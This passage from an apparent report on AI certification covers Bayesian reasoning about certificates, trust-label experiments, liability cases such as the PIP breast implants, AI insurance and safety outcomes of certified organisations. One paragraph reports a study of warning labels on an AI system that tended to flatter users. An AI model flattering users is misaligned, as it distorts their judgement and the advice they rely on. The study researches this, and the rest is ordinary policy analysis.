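The hospital should therefore go from 80 per cent sure to about 93 per cent sure.

A laxer certifier might pass 90 per cent of the software that doesn't conform. It would then issue 940 certificates, 760 of them to software that does conform, so certified software would have about an 81 per cent chance of conforming. The hospital could have been 80 per cent sure without the certificate. The certifier could still go for years without a scandal and point to its record, because four in five of its clients have good software.

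The strength of a certificate as evidence depends on how much more likely good software is to pass than bad software. For the stricter certifier the ratio is 95 to 30, or about 3.2, and for the lax one it is barely above 1. The hospital starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the software conforms and multiplies them by this ratio, which gives about 12.7 to 1 for the stricter certifier. A second certificate from an equally strict certifier whose mistakes were independent would multiply the odds again and bring the probability that the software conforms to about 98 per cent. If the second certifier only read the first one's file, the hospital would learn almost nothing new.

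The share of applicants whose software conforms matters just as much. If only 20 per cent had conforming software, the stricter certifier's certificate would raise the probability of conformity to 44 per cent. More than half its certificates would be wrong, even though it worked as carefully as before. A scheme that mostly attracts companies with something to hide, as TRUSTe's privacy seal seems to have done, faces this problem.

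These figures are about conformity to the scheme, but the hospital mainly wants to know whether the software will work on its own patients. Suppose that conforming software has an 85 per cent chance of working well there, with the hospital's ageing machines, and non-conforming software has a 50 per cent chance. The hospital should then put the chance at 78 per cent before seeing the certificate and 82 per cent afterwards, a small increase even though the certifier is fairly strict.

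All the inputs in the example are invented, and a real hospital would struggle to find better ones. It could ask the certifier how many applicants fail, which in the example is 180 in 1,000 for the stricter certifier and 60 in 1,000 for the lax one. But a low failure rate could also mean that the applicants were good, or that most of them corrected their faults and passed at the second attempt. Using planted flaws to measure an auditor's detection risk would be more useful, because it would show directly how often bad software gets through.

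### Certificates as signals

Economists use the market for used cars to explain why certificates are worth having. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), they will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse, and buyers offer still less. A maker of good X-ray software has the same problem if hospitals can't tell its product from competing ones.

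A certificate can help such a maker stand out. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) argues that certification reduces this information gap, gives companies a reason to adopt ethical principles and provides evidence that they have put those principles into practice. A certificate works as a signal only if companies with bad software find it harder to get, which is the same condition as in the Bayes example.

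They draw on management research to warn of two common failures. A company may display the symbol without doing what it stands for. The X-ray company could write its new rule about retesting, show it to the auditors and then ignore it. Or a company may do everything the programme requires without achieving the programme's purpose. The X-ray company might retest after every change, as promised, but use images so easy that the test never finds a problem. More frequent inspections would help with the first failure but not the second, which the scheme owner could fix only by changing the requirements.

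Since AI changes quickly, Cihon and colleagues suggest that certification schemes emphasise criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and adjust the technical criteria as it develops. This would keep certificates from becoming obsolete but make them less useful to our hospital, since a company can train all its developers in ethics and still sell software that misses collapsed lungs.

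### Audit as ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, took a darker view in *The Audit Society* (1997), writing about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors couldn't check all that work directly, so they increasingly checked whether organisations had systems for checking themselves. Organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit. Power thought the result was often a ritual that reassured people, whether or not it revealed how well anyone did their job. When an audit failed to prevent a scandal, people usually demanded more auditing.

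Much of this could apply to certificates for AI management systems, whose auditors mainly examine a company's procedures. A company that knows auditors will read its complaints file has a reason to keep the file tidy, which is easier than making better software. If good and bad companies learn to keep equally tidy files, they will pass equally often, and the certificate should not change what a hospital believes about the company.

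But an audit needn't stay a ritual. The pollution audits in Gujarat had become one until researchers changed the auditors' incentives. Power's account is best read as describing what happens when nobody checks the audit against what it is supposed to measure.

In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) see promise in certifying algorithms but find the history of privacy seals "dispiriting", partly because the schemes depend on members' fees. They also find little proof that users see seals as a sign of trustworthiness. If users ignore a seal, companies have little reason to pay for one unless it spares them stricter regulation.

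Their example is Safe Harbor, an agreement that let American companies receive Europeans' personal data if they joined a scheme meant to guarantee adequate privacy. TRUSTe ran one of the largest seals used for this purpose and had a long record of overlooking members' breaches or punishing them lightly. The EU's Court of Justice struck the agreement down in 2015, after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance. Until then, a seal could be valuable to a company even if no user noticed it, because it gave the company a legal way to receive the data.

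### What happens when people see a label

Researchers have since tested directly whether AI labels affect users. In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 people in Switzerland to imagine AI systems in low-stakes situations, such as recommending music, and high-stakes ones, such as diagnosing an illness. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100, learned about a certification label, and then rated the same systems again as if they were certified. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes cases and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones.

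The same people gave both ratings, with an explanation of the label in between, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. A separate group that never saw a label would have made the result more convincing.

The label also probably did not justify such a large rise in trust. It was the Swiss Digital Trust Label, a real label with 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability (which includes keeping the service running) and fair treatment of users. In separate interviews with 12 people, one pointed out that the label had no criterion for how often the AI was right, some worried about "blind trust", and only two said that "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected. Yet trust rose most in the high-stakes cases, where a wrong answer does the most damage.

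Later experiments are less consistent:

| Study | Who took part | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, 2023 | 302 people in Switzerland | Rose by 9 points out of 100 for high stakes and 7 for low stakes |
| Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024 | Online participants | Generally none, but a rise among those who trusted the issuer |
| Tausch and colleagues, 2025 | 520 people in Germany | No significant effect |
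| *Beyond Black Boxes*, 2026 | Three studies | Rose, along with willingness to use the AI |

The exception in *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) makes sense, because a seal from an organisation that people don't trust gives them little reason to trust what it certifies. The study's participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the AI system, although they understood these seals least.

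Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let an automated adviser invest. One group was told nothing about the adviser's quality, another read that TÜV, a German testing organisation, had certified it, and a third read that somebody had proved mathematically that it worked correctly. Average trust was 3.16 out of 5 with no information, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The average investment was about €51,700 with no information, €54,500 with the certificate and €56,000 with the proof, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

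The label's one effect was that people who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better, compared with people who had read nothing. The researchers didn't test whether they really did understand it better.

Participants may have responded weakly to the certificate because they read its description carefully. The text included a warning that the certificate "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", and someone who takes that seriously has little reason to hand over more money. The experiment may show that people respond weakly to certificates in general, or only to certificates that state their limits.

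In *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), by contrast, a simple label raised trust in the AI and the intention to use it. Seeing labelled systems also made people trust unlabelled ones less. Whether that is reasonable depends on how many companies apply for certification. If every maker of X-ray software applied to the stricter certifier in the Bayes example, a missing certificate would be a good reason for distrust, because only 22 per cent of rejected software conforms. If only one in ten applied, and conforming and non-conforming software were equally likely to be submitted, 79 per cent of software without a certificate would conform, compared with 80 per cent of all software. While AI certificates are rare, a small company that can't afford one may lose customers for no good reason.

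The wording of a label can matter too. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for car AI that used one word or the other. "Trustworthy" didn't significantly change their judgements of particular situations, but it made them more inclined to see the AI as benevolent. Baier's account of trust involves this kind of goodwill, which a car doesn't have. A certifier that wants people to expect accurate results and nothing more would do better to call the system reliable.

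Experiments on websites produced similar disagreements for years. *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites* (Adam, Lins and colleagues, 2024) attributes them to differences in the conditions. One such condition may be how trustworthy the product initially seemed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a theory that labels work best on moderately trustworthy systems and have less effect on those that people already trust or distrust strongly.

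### More trust or more accurate trust

None of these increases in trust shows that people trusted the right systems. To test that, researchers have to vary the quality of the AI as well as the label, as Jacovi and colleagues' test requires. Scharowski and colleagues described the same imaginary systems before and after showing the label, so they could detect whether trust increased but not whether it became more accurate.

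One experiment varied how well the AI system performed. According to a summary of *Certified But Imperfect* by OwnYourAI, a consultancy that sells help with AI governance, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people told it was certified trusted it about 11 per cent more and were about 5 per cent less vigilant. Once they had used it, their trust depended mainly on how well it performed. When a certified system did badly, it fell further short of their expectations than an uncertified one, and this reduced their trust. But the certificate made people more likely to follow an unreliable system's advice when that advice was correct.

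Experience overrode the certificate, which is encouraging, but it may not do so in a hospital. The participants could evidently tell how well the system was performing. A hospital that sees 40 collapsed lungs a year would expect software that catches 95 per cent of them to miss two and software that catches 90 per cent to miss four. Telling the two apart would take years, even if somebody recorded every miss. Meanwhile, radiologists who had become less vigilant because of the certificate would be less likely to find the misses.

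More specific information seems to help people choose. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), by Erlei, Cau and colleagues, describes a small experimental market in which people could do tasks themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or delegate them to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Without information about quality, people used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were. When they could see each system's accuracy score, they avoided most of the bad ones, even though the score left out how well the system would cope with new data. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems.

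But the scores didn't change how often people delegated. In another version of the experiment, people could see everything relevant about each system and find ones that were right 90 per cent of the time. They still delegated only about 58 per cent of the tasks and lost about a fifth of what they could have earned. Information helped them choose between systems more than it helped them decide whether to use one. An accuracy score also gives them more information than a certificate, which shows only that a system passed.

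Warnings have a similar limit. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people interacted with an AI system that tended to flatter them. Those who saw a label warning of this rated the system's moral trustworthiness lower, by a bit less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and were less inclined to use it again. But the warnings had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. If certificates work the same way, a survey that finds more trust may be weak evidence of whether a radiologist will stop checking the bottom of the queue.

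People seem to distinguish between kinds of certificate, and partly in the right way. Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, found that self-certification by a company had a negligible effect on how trustworthy users considered its AI. For high-risk uses, users put more faith in a certificate for the application itself than in one for the development process or the management system, which is what a purchasing officer who understood the scope of each certificate would do.

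Knowing more about AI may also make people more cautious. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* also summarises interviews with 15 experts and 15 lay users, in which the lay users viewed certification more favourably. The lay users wanted certifiers to check systems every year, while the experts wanted a check after every update, which would have caught the X-ray company's new threshold.

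An experiment could use the Bayes example to test the accuracy of trust more directly. Researchers would tell one group that a certifier passes 30 per cent of bad software and another that it passes 90 per cent, then show both groups the same certificate. People who took these rates into account would be about 93 per cent sure that the software was good in the first group and 81 per cent sure in the second. If both groups gave the same answer, they would be responding to the certificate's logo and ignoring how often the certifier passes bad software.

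## Liability: who pays when a certified system fails

Suppose the X-ray software leaves a collapsed lung near the bottom of the queue, and the patient dies. The family's lawyer finds the certificate in the hospital's files and wants to know whether anybody guaranteed the software in the commercial sense, by promising to compensate the hospital or the patient if it failed.

### What certifiers disclaim

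A certifier almost certainly hasn't agreed to cover the full loss when a system it certified fails. SGS, one of the largest testing and certification companies, states in its general conditions of service that it is "neither an insurer nor a guarantor" and advises clients who want a guarantee against loss to buy insurance. The conditions limit what SGS will pay on a claim to ten times the fee or $20,000, whichever is less. If an X-ray company paid $15,000 for an audit on those terms, and the auditor's carelessness led to a recall costing $2 million, the company could recover at most $20,000 from the auditor.

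These terms are in a contract between the certifier and its client, which the hospital and the patient never agreed to. The limit may therefore not bind them, but they also have no contract to sue under. They would usually have to show that the certifier owed them a duty, failed to meet it and caused the harm as a result. Thousands of women have tried to show this in European courts.

### The PIP breast implants

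Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French maker of breast implants. Its notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and certified the design of its silicone implants in 2004. The design file specified gel from the company Nusil, but from October 2002 PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper, unauthorised gel. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV inspected PIP 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules. PIP sold almost a million defective implants, and an estimated 400,000 people were victims, mostly in Latin America.

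The French medicines agency discovered the wrong gel during a two-day inspection in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Its insurer, Allianz, tried to have the policy annulled because PIP had lied to it. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that a court made Allianz compensate 29 women but capped its cover at €3 million. That left the certifier as the obvious company to sue.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required. The EU court's answer, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), had three parts:

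- A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records.
- If there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.
- The notified body's work is there to protect patients, but national law decides when a negligent one owes them compensation.

Schmitt lost in Germany a few months later. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, but no German claimant has won on the facts. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour, the last of which became final in 2023, and reports that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims. TÜV says it "never tested the implants" because the law required it to certify only the quality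 management system. TÜV's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that French criminal courts found the company was itself a victim of the fraud.

French civil courts have been less sympathetic to TÜV. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2017, and the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence agreed in 2021. The appeal court accepted claims from 13,456 women. It rejected claims from another 6,205 because their documents didn't show that they had received the model TÜV certified (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

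In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, set out the evidence against TÜV. PIP bought none of the authorised Nusil gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year. It deleted its purchases of unauthorised gel from its computer records but did not alter the Nusil figures. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, and they told investigators that checking raw material supplies was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. The court held that the missing purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. PIP's staff hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud.

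TÜV objected that nobody could have spotted the anomaly at a glance, because the auditors would have had to pick out the orders for one gel from those for many other materials, work out how much gel the implants needed and allow for stocks from earlier years. That would be a good defence if purchases had only dipped, but it is less convincing for a year with no purchases, especially as they had already fallen sharply in 2002.

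The Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties, but it reopened the question of damages. The appeal court had blamed TÜV for implants made from April 2001, before the fraud began, even though it had also found that the auditors should have noticed the problem in November 2004. The case went to the appeal court in Lyon, whose judgments can be appealed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) cites two further French rulings from 2024, in which the courts also considered whether the certifier could have detected the defect in the circumstances.

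Three months before the ruling, Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported that the court in Aix had awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each. If all 13,456 women received that much, the total at stake would be about €223 million.

The German and French courts applied the same EU ruling but disagreed about what TÜV's auditors should have noticed. AI auditors could face the same question. Suppose the X-ray company's records state that it tested six new versions last year, each on 200 newly labelled images, but its accounts show no payments to radiologists for labelling. An auditor who never had a reason to open the accounts might escape liability, but an auditor who had both documents and didn't compare them would find it harder to do so, at least in France.

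After the scandal, the EU began requiring notified bodies to visit medical device makers unannounced at least once every five years. The European Commission now wants to relax the device rules. TÜV-Verband, the association of TÜV companies, objects in *Medizinprodukte* that the reform would largely abolish unannounced audits. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless their government assumes the liability, so a family that won a case against one could probably collect damages.

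### What a certificate does for the maker

The family would normally start with a claim against the software company. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive would apply if the software was placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a business.

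Under the directive, a maker has to compensate people injured by its defective product, even if it took every reasonable precaution. A certificate for the company's management system is mainly evidence of precautions, so it wouldn't be much of a defence. The family would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the death.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. If the family shows that the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court will presume a defect unless the company proves otherwise. Obeying the rules doesn't give the company a presumption that its product is free of defects. Compliance is a defence only if a legal requirement itself caused the defect, for instance if a law had forced the company to use the threshold that missed the collapsed lung.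 Following the medical-software association's scheme or the EU's harmonised standards wouldn't count, because both are voluntary. The AI Act's presumption of conformity concerns that Act's requirements and doesn't settle whether a product is defective.

The certificate could still help the company argue that its software met the standard people have a right to expect. A scheme that demands a 95 per cent catch rate allows one missed case in 20, so a single miss doesn't prove a defect. But the court can order the company to disclose evidence. If its logs showed that it had raised the threshold to 0.60 after the audit, the certificate would show that the software had performed better before the change.

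The directive doesn't include certifiers among the businesses that have to pay. A family that wanted money from a certifier would need a separate claim based on fault, as in the PIP cases. Chambers notes that EU law allowed such claims alongside the older directive, and the new directive preserves them.

In American negligence cases, following a recognised standard is usually evidence that a company took reasonable care, but a jury can decide that the standard was too low. Government approval sometimes gives a company more protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks most claims under state law about a device's safety. Software for sorting X-rays usually reaches the market by an easier route, based on its similarity to an existing device, and does not get this general protection.

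### Immunity in exchange for certification

Some American proposals would give private certification a similar effect. The first version of California state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), developers would then have had civil immunity for harms that a certified system caused. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this kind of independent verification, as the bill's source. A related proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball would protect certified developers of frontier models only from claims over their customers' misuse.

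There is a good case for protecting developers from lawsuits in return for certification. A developer can't know which precautions a jury will consider reasonable in five years. Specialist certifying bodies could tell it in advance what is required and revise those requirements every few months, which a legislature can't do. Few companies would volunteer for a thorough audit just to display a certification mark, but protection from lawsuits is worth a great deal to them, so certifying bodies could demand deep access and constant monitoring in return. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent to the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more in damages than it has.

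The main objection to immunity is that victims would bear the cost of a false pass. If a verifier wrongly certified the X-ray software, the patient's family would have no claim against its maker. Immunity would also remove a reason to do better than the scheme requires. Suppose an improvement costing $500,000 would prevent deaths for which the company would otherwise pay $2 million. A liable company would make the improvement to save money, but an immune one would need some other reason to make it. Immunity would also make certificates more valuable to developers, giving them more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

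Under a milder version, courts would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, but victims could prove otherwise. The family could then use the change in the threshold as evidence. Developers would have less certainty, since they would still have to defend themselves in court.

Governor Newsom signed a much-changed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, the law sets up a voluntary framework, in effect from 1 January 2027, for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems. These organisations must have relevant expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. The office does not mention immunity for developers in its summary of the law. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405 that day, creating a state registry of AI auditors.

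Brundage and colleagues want legal safe harbours for people who audit AI systems or do safety research in good faith, provided that auditors follow established best practices and the protection doesn't leave a gap in liability.

### Insurance tied to a certificate

Insurers do promise to pay when a certified system fails. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, has about 50 requirements. According to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups, the certificate is yearly, technical tests take place at least every quarter, and the price of the insurance depends on the audit.

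In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced an insurance policy that *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* describes as the first specifically for AI agents. The company qualified through AIUC-1 certification. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations (false statements an AI system makes up). Traditional insurers back the policy.

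Why You Should Join gives a longer list of what AIUC's insurance can cover, adding intellectual property disputes, harmful or defamatory outputs, and mistakes an agent makes when using other software. A death caused by a badly sorted queue isn't obviously on that list, so a hospital would need to read the policy. Every policy also has a limit, and the policyholder bears any loss above it, or the victim does if the policyholder can't pay. An insurer may also dispute a claim if the company lied to get its cover, as Allianz's attempt to annul PIP's policy shows.

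Companies can't assume that their ordinary insurance will pay when an AI system fails. Insure Your Agent, a website about AI insurance, says mainstream insurers are adding AI exclusions to general policies. It advises small businesses to negotiate an exception, find a specialist insurer or limit the agent to tasks their policy already covers. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on OECD.AI, argues that insurers should make good risk management a condition of full cover rather than exclude AI. Brundage and colleagues, who include two AIUC employees, want governments to decide quickly on insurers' pending requests for exclusions, and to require frontier AI companies that sell to governments to have explicit cover for AI risks.

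In theory, an insurer has a better reason to be strict than an ordinary certifier does. Suppose a policy costs $50,000 a year and pays up to $1 million. The chance of causing a $1 million claim that year is 2 per cent for a good agent and 20 per cent for a bad one. An insurer that certifies a bad agent can expect to pay $200,000 in claims, four times the premium.

That reasoning fails if the certifier sells the policy but somebody else pays the claims. With a 15 per cent commission and no share of the losses, the certifier would earn $7,500 from the bad agent and nothing if it refused the certificate. If it also had to pay a tenth of the claims, it could expect to lose $12,500. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Its founders argue that the company would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. The strength of its incentive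 to refuse bad agents depends on how it divides those losses with the insurers behind it.

Even an insurer that pays every claim loses nothing from harm that its policy excludes or that victims never trace to the AI system. With a $1 million limit, it loses as much from a $1 million accident as from a $1 billion one. It can also make money on a fairly risky agent by charging more, so its willingness to insure an agent doesn't show that the agent is safe. A hospital would learn more from the premium than from the certificate if it could compare the premium with what similar companies pay for the same cover.

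## Whether certified products and organisations turn out safer

Insurance premiums reflect the problems insurers expect. Researchers can also compare how many problems certified and uncertified companies actually had.

Comparisons between certified and uncertified products are easy to misread. Suppose certified X-ray software misses 5 per cent of collapsed lungs in everyday use, and uncertified software misses 8 per cent. Certification may have pushed companies to improve their software, or companies that already had good software may have applied, passed and changed nothing. Statisticians call the first explanation an effect and the second selection, and both can be true.

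The purchasing officer at our hospital may not mind whether certification makes companies safer or safer companies get certified, because certified software is more likely to be safe either way. The difference should matter a great deal to a government considering compulsory certificates. Once every company must have a certificate, having one no longer distinguishes the companies that were safer to begin with, so the only benefit left is any improvement that certification itself causes.

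Selection can also make certified companies look worse than uncertified ones, even if certification helps them. This can happen when companies with bad records have the most to gain from a certificate, as seems to have been the case with TRUSTe's privacy seals.

### Separating selection from effect

The surest way to remove selection bias is to assign the treatment at random, as the researchers did with Gujarat's audit rules. California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some of the workplaces it inspects, and ISHN's *Study* (2012) reports on an evaluation that used this random selection. The evaluation concluded that inspections save lives and don't destroy jobs. Researchers can rarely study certification this way because companies choose whether to seek a certificate.

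The next best method is to pair each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and follow both over time. Suppose a factory had ten injuries a year before certification and seven afterwards, while its uncertified match went from ten to nine. The certified factory would probably have had one fewer injury anyway, so the estimated effect of certification is a fall of two, not three. This is called a difference-in-differences estimate.

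Researchers can match certified and uncertified workplaces only on things they can observe, such as size, industry and past injuries. If a new manager who cares about safety both applies for the certificate and repairs the guard rails, this method will attribute any resulting drop in injuries to the certificate.

### Workplace safety in the United States

OHSAS 18001 was the main international standard for managing health and safety at work until ISO 45001 replaced it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required companies to set up procedures. It didn't set a maximum number of injuries, so a company with a poor safety record could get a certificate.

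Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, asked whether certified American workplaces were safer. They obtained certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the largest certification bodies and injury figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from the certification body LRQA, ten certifiers supplied details of just over 1,300 certificates. The injury figures come from a yearly survey of nearly 230,000 workplaces, which private employers must answer by law.

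The researchers could study only the certified workplaces that the survey had happened to reach. This is probably why BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* reports that they studied roughly 300.

The paper found that certification had an effect, but also that workplaces that went on to get a certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. According to LRQA, an early version of the paper linked each additional injury or illness to 21 per cent lower odds of adopting the standard within two years, and to 36 per cent lower odds if the case was serious enough to keep someone off work.

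After certification, total cases fell by 20 per cent relative to the matched workplaces, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24 per cent. LRQA says the early version found some reduction in the most severe cases, but the estimate was imprecise, as one would expect when such cases are rare.

Employers report these injuries themselves. A company that has promised its auditors a falling injury rate might become reluctant to record minor injuries, but it might just as easily start recording cases it used to overlook.

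Certifiers have described the study less cautiously than the researchers did. Bureau Veritas wrote in *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) that the study "eliminates all doubt". Viswanathan and colleagues claim only "promising evidence" that ISO 45001 will also distinguish safer workplaces.

### Different results in Denmark and Spain

Some doubt remains about whether certification itself makes workplaces safer, because a Danish study found that certified workplaces were already safer beforehand and did not improve afterwards relative to others. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched ones between 2010 and 2018. The risk of a severe accident was 14 per cent lower in the certified group two years before certification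 and 15 per cent lower three years after it. The count of all reportable accidents showed no improvement either.

If certification had cut severe accidents by a further 20 per cent, the size of the American effect on all cases, the Danish gap would have widened from 14 per cent to about 31 per cent. The reported 95 per cent confidence interval for the later gap runs from 3 to 25 per cent, so an effect that large seems unlikely in Denmark, at least for severe accidents.

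Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge that the 14 per cent may not be entirely due to selection. A company starts preparing long before the audit and may make its workplace safer in order to pass. Certification would then have improved safety, but a comparison that starts two years before the certificate would miss part of the improvement.

Certified Danish workplaces seem to put more effort into both the procedures and the substance of safety than uncertified ones, according to a survey of 4,202 workplaces in *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Uhrenholdt Madsen, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2022). An auditor looking for this effort would have found it, but the accident figures don't show that certification reduced accidents.

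A Spanish study shows that comparing certified and uncertified firms without matching them can mislead. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a national survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified. Certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 62, a difference that could be due to chance. But certified firms had 0.59 deaths per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.05 in uncertified firms, a statistically significant difference.

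Certification was more common in industries with more accidents, so these totals don't show that certification causes deaths. More people die on building sites than in estate agencies, for example. The totals also wouldn't help a customer choose between two builders.

Smaller studies also disagree. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, followed 211 listed American manufacturers and found that safety improved after certification. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite studies of four and six companies in Colombia and Iran that found no clear benefit, but such small studies could easily have missed one.

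### From injuries to AI failures

The finding about selection probably applies to ISO/IEC 42001 better than the finding about certification's effect. A company that already tests its AI carefully and records the results will find the audit cheaper and easier, so it has more reason to apply. But customers may also press companies whose AI has caused trouble to get certified, in which case worse companies would apply too, as they may have done in Spain.

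It is harder to assume that certification will improve safety for AI than for workplaces. When a worker is injured, the company usually hears about it and pays part of the cost. When X-ray software misses a patient's collapsed lung, the company that made it may never find out. A management system that relies on learning from mistakes will work less well when the company doesn't see them. Software also changes faster than most factories, so a lesson from last year's version may not apply to this year's.

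Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite a matched study of nearly 1,000 Californian companies in which injury rates fell slightly at those that adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard. This is one hint that orderly procedures can help with things they weren't designed for. A similar side benefit for AI is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

Repeating the American study for AI would be difficult for now. The first companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 have been certified for less than three years, while the injury study could draw on two decades of history. Researchers would also need failure counts from certified and uncertified companies that were required to report AI failures in the same way. Otherwise, a certified company that looked hard for failures could appear more dangerous than a competitor that didn't look.

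### Radiology software in Europe

Makers of medical software put a CE mark on it to show that it meets EU requirements. A notified body must first examine all but the lowest-risk products. Researchers have looked for published evidence that CE-marked AI products work. A hospital also needs to know whether they cause accidents, which is a separate question.

van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for peer-reviewed research on 100 CE-marked AI products in 2020 and found none for 64 of them. At least 32 of the 100 were in the lowest risk class, in which makers assess their own products.

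Similar products could also be in different classes. Two programs that looked for abnormalities on chest X-rays could carry the same mark even though a notified body had assessed one and only its maker had assessed the other. The researchers expected the EU's newer medical-device law, which has applied since May 2021, to move most of this software into classes that require an outside assessment.

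Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the search for products on sale in March 2023:

| | 2020 search | 2023 search |
|---|---|---|
| AI products examined | 100 | 173 |
| Products with any peer-reviewed research | 36% | 66% |
| Products with research on doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs | 18% | 31% |
| Studies independent of the maker | 49% | 45% |
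| Studies that collected new data as they went along | 19% | 16% |

The last two rows of the 2023 column cover only the 421 papers that the new search added, and the declines in both could be due to chance.

The second and third rows differ because most studies measured only accuracy. A typical study might count the collapsed lungs that the X-ray software found in stored images. A more demanding study would test whether radiologists make better diagnoses with the software than without it, or whether patients recover faster. Software can do well in the first kind of study and badly in the second, for instance if radiologists ignore it because it raises too many false alarms.

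The increase is partly due to products having been on the market longer. Among 85 products that appeared in both searches, the share with published research rose from 39 to 81 per cent. Many products were therefore sold with CE marks before anyone published a study of them.

A product without a published study may still have good evidence behind it. EU law requires makers to provide clinical evidence but this evidence isn't public, so a notified body may have read a convincing study that a hospital can't see. A published study may also have found that the product performed poorly, so a purchasing officer would have to read it and check whether its patients resembled the hospital's own.

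The figures are also more than three years old. Antonissen and colleagues mention two large studies of AI in breast cancer screening, MASAI and PRAIM, that appeared too late for their search. They say such evidence is still concentrated in breast imaging.

### Recalls in the United States

American data come closer to counting failures, because the FDA keeps a public record of recalls. FDA authorisation is a regulator's permission, not a certificate, but like a certifying body, the FDA examines evidence before a product reaches hospitals. Its recall record may therefore suggest what such an examination can miss.

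Nearly all AI medical devices reach the American market through 510(k), an easier route that is based on similarity to an existing device and doesn't require the maker to test the new one on patients in a forward-looking study. The FDA calls this "clearance" and uses "approval" for a stricter review.

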